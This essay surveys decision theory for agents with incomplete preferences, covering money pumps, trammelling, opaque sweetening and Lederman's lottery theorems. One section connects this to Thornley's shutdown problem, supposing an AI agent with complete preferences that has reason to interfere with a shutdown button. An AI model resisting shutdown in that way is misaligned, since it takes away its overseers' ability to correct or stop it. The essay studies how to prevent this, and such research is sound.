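# Whether uncertainty and lotteries force agents with incomplete preferences toward complete ones

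## Preference gaps, risky options and the open question

An agent has complete preferences when, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness is an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In this theory, an agent ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form, thought it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealisation. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic treatment of the theory without the axiom, found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), who quote both remarks in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, consider it beyond dispute that allowing for incomplete preferences is important.

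The traditional worry about an agent with incomplete preferences is that a series of individually acceptable choices will leave it with something worse than it could have had. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proposed a choice rule and proved that an agent following it avoids plans that are strictly worse than another available plan, even when chance events come between its choices. But the agent might still avoid such plans only by coming to act as though its preferences were complete. Petersen argues against this, but his case is weaker under risk. His argument is conceptual for decision trees that the agent knows in full, and his formal bounds assume that there are no chance events. How far uncertainty and lotteries push such an agent toward a complete ranking is therefore an open question.

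### Telling a gap from indifference

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) gives the example of someone choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown. Call the accounting job A and the clowning job B, and let A- be the same accounting job at a slightly lower salary. A- is a *souring* of A, and a slightly better version, A+, would be a *sweetening*. Anyone who likes money prefers A to A-. But they may well have no preference between A- and B, and a small raise that turns A- into A may not give them one.

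People are indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills, so adding a fourth bill to one makes everyone prefer it. The lack of preference between the two careers can survive a small improvement to one of them. Decision theorists say an agent has a *preferential gap* when it prefers neither option and is not indifferent between them. The *small-improvement test* distinguishes a gap from indifference by making one option slightly better. The agent was indifferent if any improvement, however small, creates a preference, and it had a gap if some improvement leaves it still preferring neither.

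The usual definitions of indifference and preference gaps use weak preference, the relation "at least as preferred as". An indifferent agent weakly prefers each option to the other, while an agent with a gap weakly prefers neither. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) points out that this distinction alone makes no practical difference, because replacing every indifference in an ordinary expected-utility ranking with a gap makes the agent no more exploitable. He therefore stipulates that a gap must survive at least some sourings, which are changes that make one of the options worse. The arguments that follow depend on this robustness.

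The test assumes that preferences are transitive. If the person were indifferent between A- and B, then, since she prefers A to A-, transitivity would require her to prefer A to B. She doesn't, so she is not indifferent. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove in *Small amendment arguments* that this inference is valid exactly when a strict preference followed by an indifference always yields a strict preference. The version of the test that makes an option slightly worse needs the same condition with the indifference first. A weaker assumption called Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one, still guarantees a gap somewhere among the three options, though perhaps not between the two being tested. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Thomas Raleigh points out that if we assume completeness instead, the same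 reactions show that transitivity fails. That is a fair objection to inferring gaps directly from a person's reactions to small raises. It doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences are transitive by construction, and such agents are easy to define.

### Several utility functions at once

The easiest way is to give the agent a set of utility functions in place of a single one. Under the *multi-utility rule*, the agent weakly prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. Two functions are enough for the job example:

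| | A- | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| u2 | 0 | 1 | -9 |

Both functions rank A above A-, so the agent prefers A to A-. The clowning job B beats A by 9 on u1 but loses to A by 10 on u2. Because the two functions rank A and B in opposite orders, the agent has a preference gap between them. The same is true of A- and B, since B scores 10 against A-'s 0 on u1 and -9 against 0 on u2. The gap with B therefore remains when the accounting job improves from A- to A, which is the result that indicates a preference gap in the small-improvement test.

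The rule applies unchanged to lotteries, which are options that yield each of several prizes with a known probability. A coin toss between A- and B has an expected value of 5 on u1 and -4.5 on u2. Getting A for certain has a value of 1 on both, so the agent has a preference gap between the coin toss and A.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) offers two interpretations of the set of functions. They can be tastes or risk attitudes that one decision maker might turn out to have, or several agents who together make up the decision maker. The mathematics is the same either way, though the second interpretation makes it tempting to ask what those agents would agree to.

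Any agent who follows the rule satisfies strong independence and mixture continuity. Strong independence means that mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change the preference between them. Mixture continuity roughly means that a preference can't break off suddenly as probabilities approach a limit. McCarthy and colleagues show that the converse holds in every space of countable dimension, which includes all lotteries over a finite list of prizes. In these spaces, any transitive preferences that meet both conditions have a multi-utility form, even if they are incomplete. The converse can fail in spaces of uncountable dimension, but ordinary decision trees with finitely many prizes don't involve such spaces.

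### What the agent may choose

Preferences with gaps need a choice rule of their own. The textbook rule, optimality, permits an option only if the agent weakly prefers it to every alternative. Offered A and B, our agent has no such option, and the rule permits nothing. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that when two alternatives are incomparable, choosing either should normally be permissible. *Maximality* delivers this. An option is maximal when the agent does not strictly prefer any available alternative to it. From A and B, both are maximal. From A- and B, both are maximal again. (Bradley himself favours a stricter rule, strong maximality, but it differs from maximality only when preferences are intransitive, and multi-utility preferences never are.)

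When the agent can choose among A, A- and B, A- is no longer acceptable because the agent prefers A to it, but B still is. Adding A therefore rules out only one of two options that were both acceptable as a pair. This cannot happen to an agent with complete and transitive preferences, because if it finds two options equally good, it prefers a third option either to both or to neither. Much of what is odd about sequences of choices with preference gaps comes from this, since moving through a decision tree keeps adding and removing options.

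A *completion* is a complete ranking that keeps all the agent's existing preferences and fills its gaps. These three prizes allow five completions: B can go above A, level with A, between A and A-, level with A-, or below A-. Bradley notes that Suzumura consistency is necessary and sufficient for a complete and transitive extension to exist. Taking a weighted average of the utility functions is one way to get completions over lotteries too. With weight w on u1 and the rest on u2, A- gets 0, A gets 1, and B gets 19w - 9. Equal weights put B at 0.5, between the two accounting jobs. B ranks above A if w is above 10/19, and below A- if w is below 9/19. Choosing w amounts to fixing an exchange rate between the two functions, which the multi-utility rule alone does not do.

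### A trade in two steps

A money pump is a series of offers that ends with the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. The one that targets preference gaps most directly is what Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. It involves no chance, and the agent knows both offers in advance.

1. The agent holds A. An exploiter offers B in exchange. The agent prefers neither, so nothing in its preferences forbids the trade.
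2. The agent now holds B. The exploiter offers A-. Again the agent prefers neither, and again nothing forbids the trade.

An agent that accepts both trades has swapped its accounting job for the same job at a lower salary. Its utility goes from 1 to 10 to 0 on u1, and from 1 to -9 to 0 on u2. It ends up worse off on both functions, but the loss comes from the second trade on u1 and from the first on u2. No agent with a completion of these preferences would accept both trades. Accepting the first means ranking B at least as high as A, and accepting the second means ranking A- at least as high as B, which together put A- at least as high as A.

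The agent did not have to make these trades, however. Gustafsson calls a pump *forcing* when rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and *non-forcing* when going along is never irrational but is optional at some step. The single-souring pump is non-forcing. The agent may stop at B, having swapped an accounting job for a clowning job, and the exploiter then gains nothing. Gustafsson still holds that knowingly paying for what one could have kept is irrational, that the error in this case lies in the first trade, and that, with further premises, a longer series of offers can force the loss.

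Petersen's standard is safety from both kinds of pump. An agent is *invulnerable* in this sense if its preferences never force or permit it to follow a plan that is strictly worse than another available plan. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face. Whether the agent with u1 and u2 is invulnerable depends on how it treats its own future choices.

A *myopic* agent treats each offer as if it were the last, and may accept both trades. A *naive* agent compares the results of all the plans still open to it and starts on an acceptable one, without checking whether it will follow through. At the start the plans lead to A, B or A-, and maximality excludes A- because A is better. Suppose the agent chooses the plan that leads to B. Once it has B, A is no longer available, so maximality compares only B and A- and permits A-, the loss it excluded at the start. Petersen's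 rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, prevents this by also excluding plans that were earlier worse than an alternative.

A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do later and reasons backwards from the end of the tree. If its preferences have gaps, it can't predict its choice at the second offer, where it might either keep B or take A-. Petersen uses a method from Wlodek Rabinowicz called splitting. The agent solves the tree once supposing it would keep B and again supposing it would take A-, then chooses among the solutions. On the first supposition it may end with A or B, and on the second it stays with A, so it never ends with A-. Gustafsson is more cautious and recommends refusing the first offer if the agent cannot rule out ending with A-. Giving up A then has a possible downside and, since the agent doesn't prefer B to A, no compensating benefit. Refusing ensures that the agent avoids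 A-, but it also rules out B, even though the agent doesn't prefer A to B.

A *resolute* agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers a different plan. It picks A or B and ends up with the one it picked.

So under certainty an agent can avoid the money pump in several ways, but these affect how it chooses between A- and B. An agent that has traded A for B and follows Petersen's rule will always turn down A-. If it had been offered A- and B without the earlier trade, it could have taken either. The agent still has the preference gap, but the gap makes no difference to what it does at this point in the tree. This kind of effect is called *trammelling* when sequential choice rules out options that the agent was free to take, so that it comes to choose as if some of its gaps were filled. Petersen denies that the two-step trade is a case of trammelling, because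 A- was never permitted in the full tree.

### Why anyone wants gaps that last

Philosophers had discussed incomplete preferences for decades before Thornley's proposal for AI systems that neither resist nor seek shutdown gave the question its present form. Suppose a useful agent prefers one long run of operation to another, say because it makes two dollars in the first and one dollar in the second. If its preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between at most one of these long runs and any given shorter run, in which someone presses the shutdown button earlier. This is the small-improvement test again, with completeness ruling out a preference gap. The agent must therefore care when shutdown happens in at least one comparison, and may have a reason to interfere with the button. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences among runs of the same length but not between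 any two runs of different lengths.

The remedy works only as long as the preference gaps last, and an agent in the world seldom chooses its shutdown time directly, instead taking actions that make early shutdown more or less likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Thornley's theorem that, under certain assumptions, whether an agent blocks the shutdown button depends on its preference between the lottery it predicts if nobody presses the button and the lottery it predicts if somebody does. The agent therefore needs preference gaps between lotteries as well as between certain outcomes, which is why Thornley adds a principle for risky options, Timestep Dominance.

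### Where risk comes in

Risk can enter a decision problem at three different places, and an argument about one of them often says little about the others.

The options themselves may be lotteries. An agent that chooses once between A and a coin toss over A- and B faces risk but no sequence of choices. The question is then what its preference gaps between prizes imply about its preference gaps between lotteries.

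Chance can also affect what happens between the agent's choices. For example, the agent might trade A for B, and a coin toss might then decide whether the exploiter returns to offer A-. A point in the tree where chance determines what happens next is called a *chance node* (Petersen calls it a "natural node"). The agent's plan must now include a response to an offer that may never come. Uncertainty about which tree the agent is in can be represented the same way, by making the possible trees branches of one larger tree that starts with a chance node.

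The agent may instead not have foreseen the tree. It trades A for B believing this is the last trade, having assigned no probability to a further offer, and an exploiter then offers it A-. Petersen calls this unawareness. For an agent with preference gaps, it is worse than ordinary uncertainty because the agent has no earlier plan that covers the case, so it cannot appeal to what such a plan would have permitted. Petersen's formal limits on trammelling cover trees with unforeseen branches but no chance nodes. He left trees with both for later work.

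### Four questions in one

Whether risk pushes agents with preference gaps toward complete preferences is several questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others.

*Can anyone exploit the gaps under risk?* When chance is involved, a good plan can have a bad result, so the two need to be judged separately. A plan is *ex ante dominated* when it is strictly worse than an available alternative, judging both as lotteries before any chance event resolves. An *outcome-level loss* is ending with a prize strictly worse than one the agent could have had for certain. The coin toss between A- and B is not ex ante dominated by A, since it has higher expected utility than A under u1, but half the time it leaves the agent with A- when it could have had A. Such a loss alone doesn't show that risk makes gaps exploitable, because an agent with u1 as its only utility function would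 take the same gamble and lose just as often.

The question of trammelling is whether permitted options disappear. It concerns what the agent's preferences and choice rule allow, regardless of what the agent then does. Bradley distinguishes the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and those the agent actually makes. Picking B over A on one occasion does not by itself make A impermissible.

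John Wentworth, in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, is concerned with preference gaps that affect an agent's behaviour, and in an exchange with Petersen he doubted that permission was the right thing to measure. If an agent settles on a plan at the start and then acts exactly as some completion of its preferences would, the other options it was permitted to take offer little reassurance to someone who may need to shut it down. It is hard to tell from a single decision tree whether an agent's behaviour matches a complete ranking. In the two-step trade, an agent following Petersen's rule ends with A or B and never with A-, but so would an agent with complete preferences that ranked A and B equally. Distinguishing them requires a separate choice between A- and B, where only the agent with the gap might take A-.

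An agent might decide to fill its own preference gaps even if no one can money-pump it and its behavior fits no completion of its preferences. Wentworth treats the agent's utility functions as subagents that could strike a bargain, each giving way in the cases where it has less at stake. Thornley takes an agent without a preference to choose sometimes one option and sometimes the other, whereas Wentworth takes it to refuse to trade either for the other. On Wentworth's reading, an agent holding A would turn down B, so the two-step trade would never begin. The pressure on such an agent to complete its preferences comes from the gains it misses by refusing. Petersen replied by asking for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, and not merely its subagents, strictly prefers to what it would have done anyway.

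## How gaps between prizes carry over to lotteries

A money pump cannot exploit an agent that chooses only once between lotteries. The agent still has to rank the lotteries, though, and its preferences over prizes determine less of that ranking than one might expect. Philosophers have constructed two cases in which plausible principles conflict on whether an agent with a gap between A and B also has a gap between two lotteries that each yield A or B. In both cases, chance seems to produce a preference that the prizes alone do not.

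### Opaque sweetening

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) described an agent that prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has gaps between A and B, between A+ and B, and between A and B+.

Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, retells Hare's case with two vacations. A is a ski trip, B is a beach trip, and a plus sign stands for an extra dollar. Someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight. If it lands heads, the ski voucher goes into the larger of two boxes and the beach voucher into the regular one. If it lands tails, the vouchers go into the opposite boxes. Then someone adds a dollar to the larger box.

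| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | A+ | B+ |
| Regular box | B | A |

Both boxes give an even chance of each vacation, and the larger one comes with a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the agent is choosing between A+ (A plus the dollar) and B, and if it landed tails, between B+ and A. The agent has no preference in either case. So although the dollar makes the larger box look like the obvious choice, anyone with the same tastes who could see the coin would have no reason to insist on it.

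Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, treat this as a conflict between two principles. *Stochastic Dominance* requires an agent to prefer lottery A to lottery B when, for every prize, A gives at least as great a chance as B of something at least as preferred as that prize, and for some prize A gives a greater chance. *Statewise Maximality* compares the options one coin result at a time. It allows the agent to lack a preference for the larger box if the agent doesn't prefer the larger box's contents to the regular box's under any coin result.

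The textbook definition of Stochastic Dominance needs revising when there are gaps between prizes. Suppose one lottery gives slightly more than a two-thirds chance of both two apples and two oranges, and otherwise nothing. Another gives a one-third chance each of two apples, two oranges, or both. The first dominates on the textbook definition, although only it can leave the agent with nothing. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, adopts a fix from the philosopher Jeffrey Russell. On this definition, one lottery dominates another if the two can be divided into slices of equal probability and paired off so that the first gives a prize at least as preferred in every pair and a strictly preferred prize in at least one. The larger box passes this test, with A+ paired with A and B+ with B.

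The multi-utility rule gives the same verdict. For any utility function u in the agent's set, the larger box beats the regular one by half of [u(A+) − u(A)] + [u(B+) − u(B)]. How u ranks A against B makes no difference, because both boxes give the same chance of each kind of prize. If the prizes are the accounting and clowning jobs, and the sweetener adds 1 on both functions, the larger box scores 6.5 on u1 and −3 on u2, against 5.5 and −4 for the regular box. The same reasoning covers every lottery that passes the pairing test, since each slice does at least as well as its partner on every function. Hare cautiously favours this approach, which he calls Prospectism. Stochastic Dominance doesn't need the utility functions, and Tarsney, in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), sees an advantage in its recovering intuitive verdicts where gaps leave expected value undefined.

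### The case for going state by state

One defence of Statewise Maximality appeals to deference. The agent knows that it would not prefer the larger box if it knew how the coin fell, so it may adopt that attitude now. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *The Limits of Kindness*, a later book by Hare, describes a rescuer who would have no preference between saving one person in three hours and a different person in two and a half. On this view, the rescuer may still have no preference when they don't know which person is in which situation.

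However, deferring to a better-informed self is a bad policy in general. Francis and Gustafsson imagine one ticket that pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and a second that pays the reverse. The agent knows that it won't be indifferent between them once it sees the coin, but it should be indifferent beforehand. A defender therefore has to explain why the agent may adopt its future lack of preference but not its future lack of indifference. Restricting deference to positive attitudes doesn't help, because "prefers one or the other" looks positive, and the agent also shouldn't defer to that attitude here. Restricting deference to attitudes that settle what to choose doesn't help either. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that a fully informed self would reject not betting, but not betting is still the right choice if the odds are bad enough.

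The other defence, which Francis and Gustafsson trace to Miriam Schoenfield, starts from the purpose of ranking lotteries at all. The agent cares about prizes, it is certain that the larger box will not get it a prize it prefers, and a requirement to take that box seems to go beyond anything it cares about. To turn this into a rule, one might score each state for whichever option has the preferred prize there, and treat states with gaps as neutral. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle:

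| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

The agent prefers G1's prize to G2's in the first state and has a gap between their prizes in the other two, so it prefers G1 to G2. Likewise, it prefers G2 to G3 because of the second state, and G3 to G1 because of the third. But if the states are equally likely, all three give the same chances of the same prizes.

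They suggest that a better way to respect the importance of prizes is to look at the features that make them attractive. Suppose the boxes hold a career in law, which pays better, and a career in poetry, which is more fulfilling. Whatever fulfilment one box offers on heads, the other offers on tails, so the boxes are equal in fulfilment. The sweetened box is better in money by a dollar. The agent still has no overall preference between the careers, but every feature it cares about is either balanced between the boxes or better in the sweetened one.

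Francis and Gustafsson also give a direct argument from two premises. One is transitivity. The other is the Sure-Thing Principle, which tells an agent comparing two gambles to ignore any state in which they pay the same. Call an agent *coin-flip indifferent* between X and Y if it doesn't care which of them comes with heads and which with tails. Now take three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
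|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | X | Z | Y |
| G2 | Y | Z | X |
| G3 | Z | Y | X |
| G4 | Z | X | Y |

Each row differs from the one above it only by a swap of two prizes. An agent that is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z is therefore indifferent between each row and the next, and so between G1 and G4. G1 and G4 give the same prize in the third state and swap X and Z in the others, so the agent is also coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

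Let X be an apple, Z an orange and Y a dose of poison. The agent has a gap between the apple and the orange, but either is better than poison in every respect. If ordinary reasoning about chances works anywhere, it works for an apple against poison and for an orange against poison, so the agent is coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange. Replacing the apple and orange with A and B, the agent is indifferent between the regular box and an unsweetened copy of the larger one. The larger box is a dollar better than its copy however the coin lands, so by transitivity it is also better than the regular box. Someone could resist this conclusion by rejecting the Sure-Thing Principle, a close relative of Independence, and there are serious reasons to consider giving up Independence.

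### The cost of never doing worse

A related principle forbids an agent to prefer one option to another that never does worse. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019), Doody calls this the *Never Worse Principle* and argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps must violate transitivity if it obeys the principle. For example, the agent prefers the larger box to its unsweetened copy, and is indifferent between the copy and the regular box, which offer the same chances. Transitivity would therefore require the agent to prefer the larger box to the regular one, but the principle forbids that preference.

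Violating transitivity exposes an agent to money pumps. An agent with gaps is already exposed to one, but Doody considers the pump against intransitive preferences more serious. Francis and Gustafsson likewise note that the best pumps against cyclic preferences need fewer assumptions than those against gaps. The two-step trade from A to B to A- supports their point, since nothing forces an agent with gaps to complete it.

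*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* also contains Doody's objection to the multi-utility verdict, which concerns options that do better in some states and worse in none. If G2 in the cycle above pays B+ instead of B in the third state, G1 is still better in the first state, and the other two states still present gaps. But G2 now offers equal chances of A, A+ and B+, while G1 offers equal chances of A, A+ and B, so both Stochastic Dominance and the multi-utility rule require the agent to prefer G2. Doody finds it implausible that choosing G1 would be irrational. Francis and Gustafsson reply that Doody's reasons for permitting this choice are equally reasons for preferring G1, and that a general rule of preferring options like G1 produces the cycle. I think this reply is persuasive against a general rule, but it does little to remove the discomfort of calling the choice of G1 irrational.

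### Apples and oranges

Stochastic Dominance settles Hare's case, but it does not rank the options in a second case, from Lederman. A consumer likes apples and oranges but has no fixed exchange rate between them. Let (4, −2) mean gaining four apples and giving up two oranges, and let (0, 0) mean keeping the current stock. The consumer prefers more of either fruit, but has a gap between (0, 0) and each of the trades (4, −2) and (−2, 4). Someone offers a coin toss that yields (4, −2) on heads and (−2, 4) on tails. Both trades together would yield (2, 2), but the toss delivers only one of them.

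On average, the toss yields one extra apple and one extra orange. *Expectationalism* is the principle that an agent is indifferent between a lottery and its average bundle, with the average taken separately for each fruit. Under *Negative Dominance*, an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some prize in the first to some prize in the second.

Lederman's simplest result, Proposition 2.1, is that Expectationalism and Negative Dominance cannot both hold here. By Expectationalism, the consumer is indifferent between the toss and (1, 1). Since the consumer prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0), they must also prefer the toss to (0, 0). But they prefer neither prize of the toss to (0, 0), so this preference violates Negative Dominance.

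The result as first stated assumes that every exchange of one fruit for the other falls in a gap. The proof requires much less, and the result still holds if the consumer would happily give up one orange for a hundred apples. It is enough that some bundle has gaps with two others, and that the straight line between those two passes through a bundle the agent ranks above or below the first. Here the line from (4, −2) to (−2, 4) passes through (1, 1). Lederman calls this a non-convex region of gaps, and the domain must be "rich" in this sense. An agent could avoid it by having gaps only over giving up oranges for apples, not apples for oranges, but it is hard to see why anyone's tastes would work that way.

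Negative Dominance is much weaker than Statewise Maximality. It applies only when the agent prefers no prize of one lottery to any prize of the other, regardless of which coin results yield them. The principle does not apply to the vacation boxes, because the agent prefers A+ to A, so someone who insists on the larger box can still accept Negative Dominance. Swapping heads and tails, which helped in Hare's case, changes nothing in Lederman's. With complete preferences, Negative Dominance reduces to the truism that a lottery cannot be preferred to another if its best prize is no better than the other's worst prize.

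### The conflict with Independence

The main theorem, Proposition 2.2, shows that giving up Expectationalism is not enough, although this is the obvious response and Lederman finds it natural. The reason to give it up is that a toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) also averages (1, 1), and the average leaves out how many oranges come with each number of apples.

The theorem replaces Expectationalism with two weaker-looking principles. *Unidimensional Expectations* applies only to lotteries whose prizes differ in a single fruit, and makes the agent indifferent between such a lottery and its average. That is close to a definition of valuing each fruit linearly and being neutral about risk. The other is *Independence*, which every multi-utility agent satisfies: mixing the same third lottery into two options doesn't change the preference between them. The proof uses two lotteries with four equally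 likely prizes:

| Chance | Original lottery | Improved lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 1/4 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| 1/4 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 1/4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) involves only apples and averages (0, 0). An even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4) involves only oranges and also averages (0, 0). By Independence, the agent is indifferent between its current stock and the original lottery, which mixes the two.
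2. The improved lottery adds four oranges to one prize and four apples to another. The agent prefers it to the original, and so to its current stock.
3. In the improved lottery, (−4, 4) and (0, 4) both contain four oranges, and an even chance of them is worth (−2, 4). Likewise (4, 0) and (4, −4) both contain four apples, and an even chance of them is worth (4, −2). By Independence, the agent is indifferent between the improved lottery and an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2).
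4. That is the coin toss. The agent therefore prefers the toss to its current stock, which violates Negative Dominance.

The richness assumption is that, for some positive a and b, the agent has a gap between (0, 0) and (a, −b/2) and another between (0, 0) and (−a/2, b). Setting a and b to 4 gives the two trades in the example. A further version drops linearity and risk neutrality. Roughly, it is enough that any lottery over one fruit is worth some sure amount of that fruit between the lottery's best and worst prizes, and that any intermediate amount is worth some such lottery.

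In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman also uses Unidimensional Expectations to argue against Statewise Maximality. Restated with apples and oranges, his example compares two gambles. The first yields −4 apples on heads and 4 on tails, which averages zero. The second yields −2 oranges on heads and 4 on tails, which averages one orange, so the agent should prefer it. But switching from the first to the second gains 4 apples and loses 2 oranges on heads, and loses 4 apples and gains 4 oranges on tails. The agent plausibly has a gap in both states, so Statewise Maximality permits it to have no preference between the gambles. Deferentialism, Hare's worked-out alternative to Prospectism, does worse still. It lets the agent apply a different utility function in each state, and so permits it to refuse an even chance of winning a hundred marbles or losing one. The agent can use a function that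 barely values marbles in the winning state and one that values little else in the losing state.

### Dropping Independence

Because these assumptions can't all hold, Lederman builds a theory that keeps the gaps and Negative Dominance and gives up Independence. In this theory, an agent values a lottery at its average only when it can rank every pair of the lottery's prizes. It can rank (4, 4) and (−2, −2), so it is indifferent between a toss for those prizes and (1, 1), and it prefers the toss to its current stock. For a toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4), which it can't rank, the agent has a gap between the toss and (0, 0). Proposition 3.1 shows that this treatment of averages is consistent with both Stochastic Dominance and Negative Dominance, at least when every exchange between the fruits falls in a gap. An agent can therefore give up Independence without forgoing the larger box.

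A theory of this kind must reject step 1 or step 3 of the proof, and Lederman's rejects both. It violates Independence because the agent is indifferent between (0, 0) and the apple lottery, and between (0, 0) and the orange lottery, but not between (0, 0) and an even chance of playing one or the other. The agent must violate Independence even though it is neutral about risk in each fruit, so the violation can't be explained by the extra value people place on certainty, which explains the violations in Maurice Allais's examples from the 1950s. Lederman has no explanation for the theory's violation and so does not endorse the theory.

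### Dropping Negative Dominance

The multi-utility rule keeps Independence. Give the consumer two functions, one that values an orange at three apples and one that values an apple at three oranges:

| | Apples + 3 × oranges | 3 × apples + oranges |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (4, −2) | −2 | 10 |
| (−2, 4) | 10 | −2 |
| Coin toss between them | 4 | 4 |

The two functions rank each trade differently relative to the current stock, but both rank the toss above it, so the agent prefers the toss. Lederman proves that under the multi-utility rule, Unidimensional Expectations implies full Expectationalism. Without Unidimensional Expectations, a large enough set of functions can satisfy Negative Dominance. For example, one function might assign 1 to any bundle with at least the current amount of both fruits and 0 to every other bundle. The toss scores 0 on that function and the current stock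 scores 1, so the gap between them remains. But an agent with such a function in its set no longer values apples linearly, and it would be odd to require every agent with gaps to have one.

Lederman finds the preference for the toss hard to understand. When offered the current stock and both trades together, the consumer has no preference among the three and could take any of them. If the choice is instead between the current stock and a coin toss between the two trades, the consumer prefers the toss, even though they don't value coin tosses as such and the toss will give them one of those same trades. An agent like this must care about what Lederman calls global features of a gamble, over and above its prizes.

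Francis and Gustafsson think the mistake lies in Negative Dominance. In their example, a job offer comes with a choice between two packages. The plain package is $160,000 and 35 days of vacation. The mystery package is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably take the plain package, even with no preference between it and either possible result of the mystery package. They say Negative Dominance amounts to an "overall-ranking fetish", because it requires the agent to care about how whole prizes rank and ignore the salary and vacation that make them worth having.

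The two sides disagree about whether an apple gained on heads can make up for an apple lost on tails when the oranges change as well. Francis and Gustafsson add up each good across states and then compare the totals. Lederman fully accepts adding only when the other good stays fixed. In the job example, adding seems like common sense, and Independence comes with a simple general theory, so dropping Negative Dominance seems the better of these two options. Lederman's three-way choice still needs an answer.

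One possible answer treats gaps as vagueness. Perhaps it is unsettled which of the two trades is better than the current stock, but settled that at least one of them is and that the toss is too. A preference for the toss would then be based on what is settled. This answer works only if some complete ranking underlies the vagueness, so it doesn't help an agent that has no such ranking.

### Dropping the gaps

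If preferences are complete, all of these principles can hold together, which is some evidence that rational preferences must be complete, though Lederman doesn't consider it strong. Suppose neither of two options is better for someone and they are not equally good. It would be strange to insist that the person form a preference anyway. The puzzle therefore supports complete preferences only as far as it supports a complete ranking of how good outcomes are, and Lederman doubts that difficulties with gambles reveal much about outcomes. For example, bundles of dollar bills are easy to compare, and the difficulty of comparing casino gambles gives nobody a reason to revise their view of the bundles.

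Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, press the case for completeness further with an argument about how good outcomes are for several people. Suppose that two lives, a and b, are incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good, and that a+ is slightly better than a. Two people's lives depend on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | (a, b) | (b, a) |
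| Lottery 2 | (a+, a) | (b, b) |

The first person has an even chance of a or b in Lottery 1, and of a+ or b in Lottery 2. The second person has an even chance of a or b in both. Lottery 2 is therefore better for the first person and equally good for the second. A principle called Personal Good implies that Lottery 2 is better overall. The principle ranks one lottery above another when everyone has the same chance of existing in both, nobody's prospects are worse by the standard of Stochastic Dominance, and somebody's are better.

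However, each outcome of Lottery 2 is incomparable with each outcome of Lottery 1. The pair (b, b) differs from each Lottery 1 outcome in one person's life, which is b instead of the incomparable a. The pair (a, a) is incomparable with both outcomes of Lottery 1 for the same reason, and should remain so after a small improvement to one of its lives. Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 is not better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts both principles, along with modest assumptions about how incomparable lives make outcomes incomparable, must deny that lives can be incomparable. They extend the argument to incomparable distributions of lives across groups, which covers disputes about population size and equality.

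This argument does not use Independence, so rejecting that principle, which would answer Lederman's theorem, does not answer it. It relies instead on Personal Good, which some egalitarians reject because it leaves no room for a separate concern with how equal people's lives turn out. Personal Good is plausible because people have interests that a decision should respect. That reason does not carry over to an agent torn between apples and oranges, who has no duty of fairness to either fruit. Tarsney and colleagues regard rejecting Negative Dominance as the most natural move for anyone committed to incomparability.

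### Which gaps close

The multi-utility rule adds preferences over lotteries, but none of them ranks the prizes themselves. In the vacation boxes, every way of ranking skiing against the beach favours the box with the dollar, so preferring that box doesn't imply a preference between the two vacations.

The coin toss over fruit is more informative. If an agent with complete preferences and a single utility function prefers the toss to its current stock, it must also prefer at least one of the two trades to the stock, because otherwise the toss could not be better on average. Preferring the toss therefore rules out completions in which neither trade is better than the stock. It does not settle which trade is better than the stock, and an agent offered either trade alone still has a gap.

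Whether the gap carries over to a lottery depends on the odds. Let p be the chance of (4, −2). The lottery scores 10 − 12p on the function that favours oranges and 12p − 2 on the one that favours apples. Both scores are positive when p lies between 1/6 and 5/6, so the agent prefers the lottery to its current stock. Outside that range, one prize is so likely that one of the scores is negative, and the gap between the lottery and the current stock returns.

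Gaps can also appear between lotteries when there are none between the prizes. Tarsney and colleagues give the example of outcomes that can all be ranked by total welfare, where the ranking of gambles over them depends on which of a range of reasonable attitudes to risk one takes.

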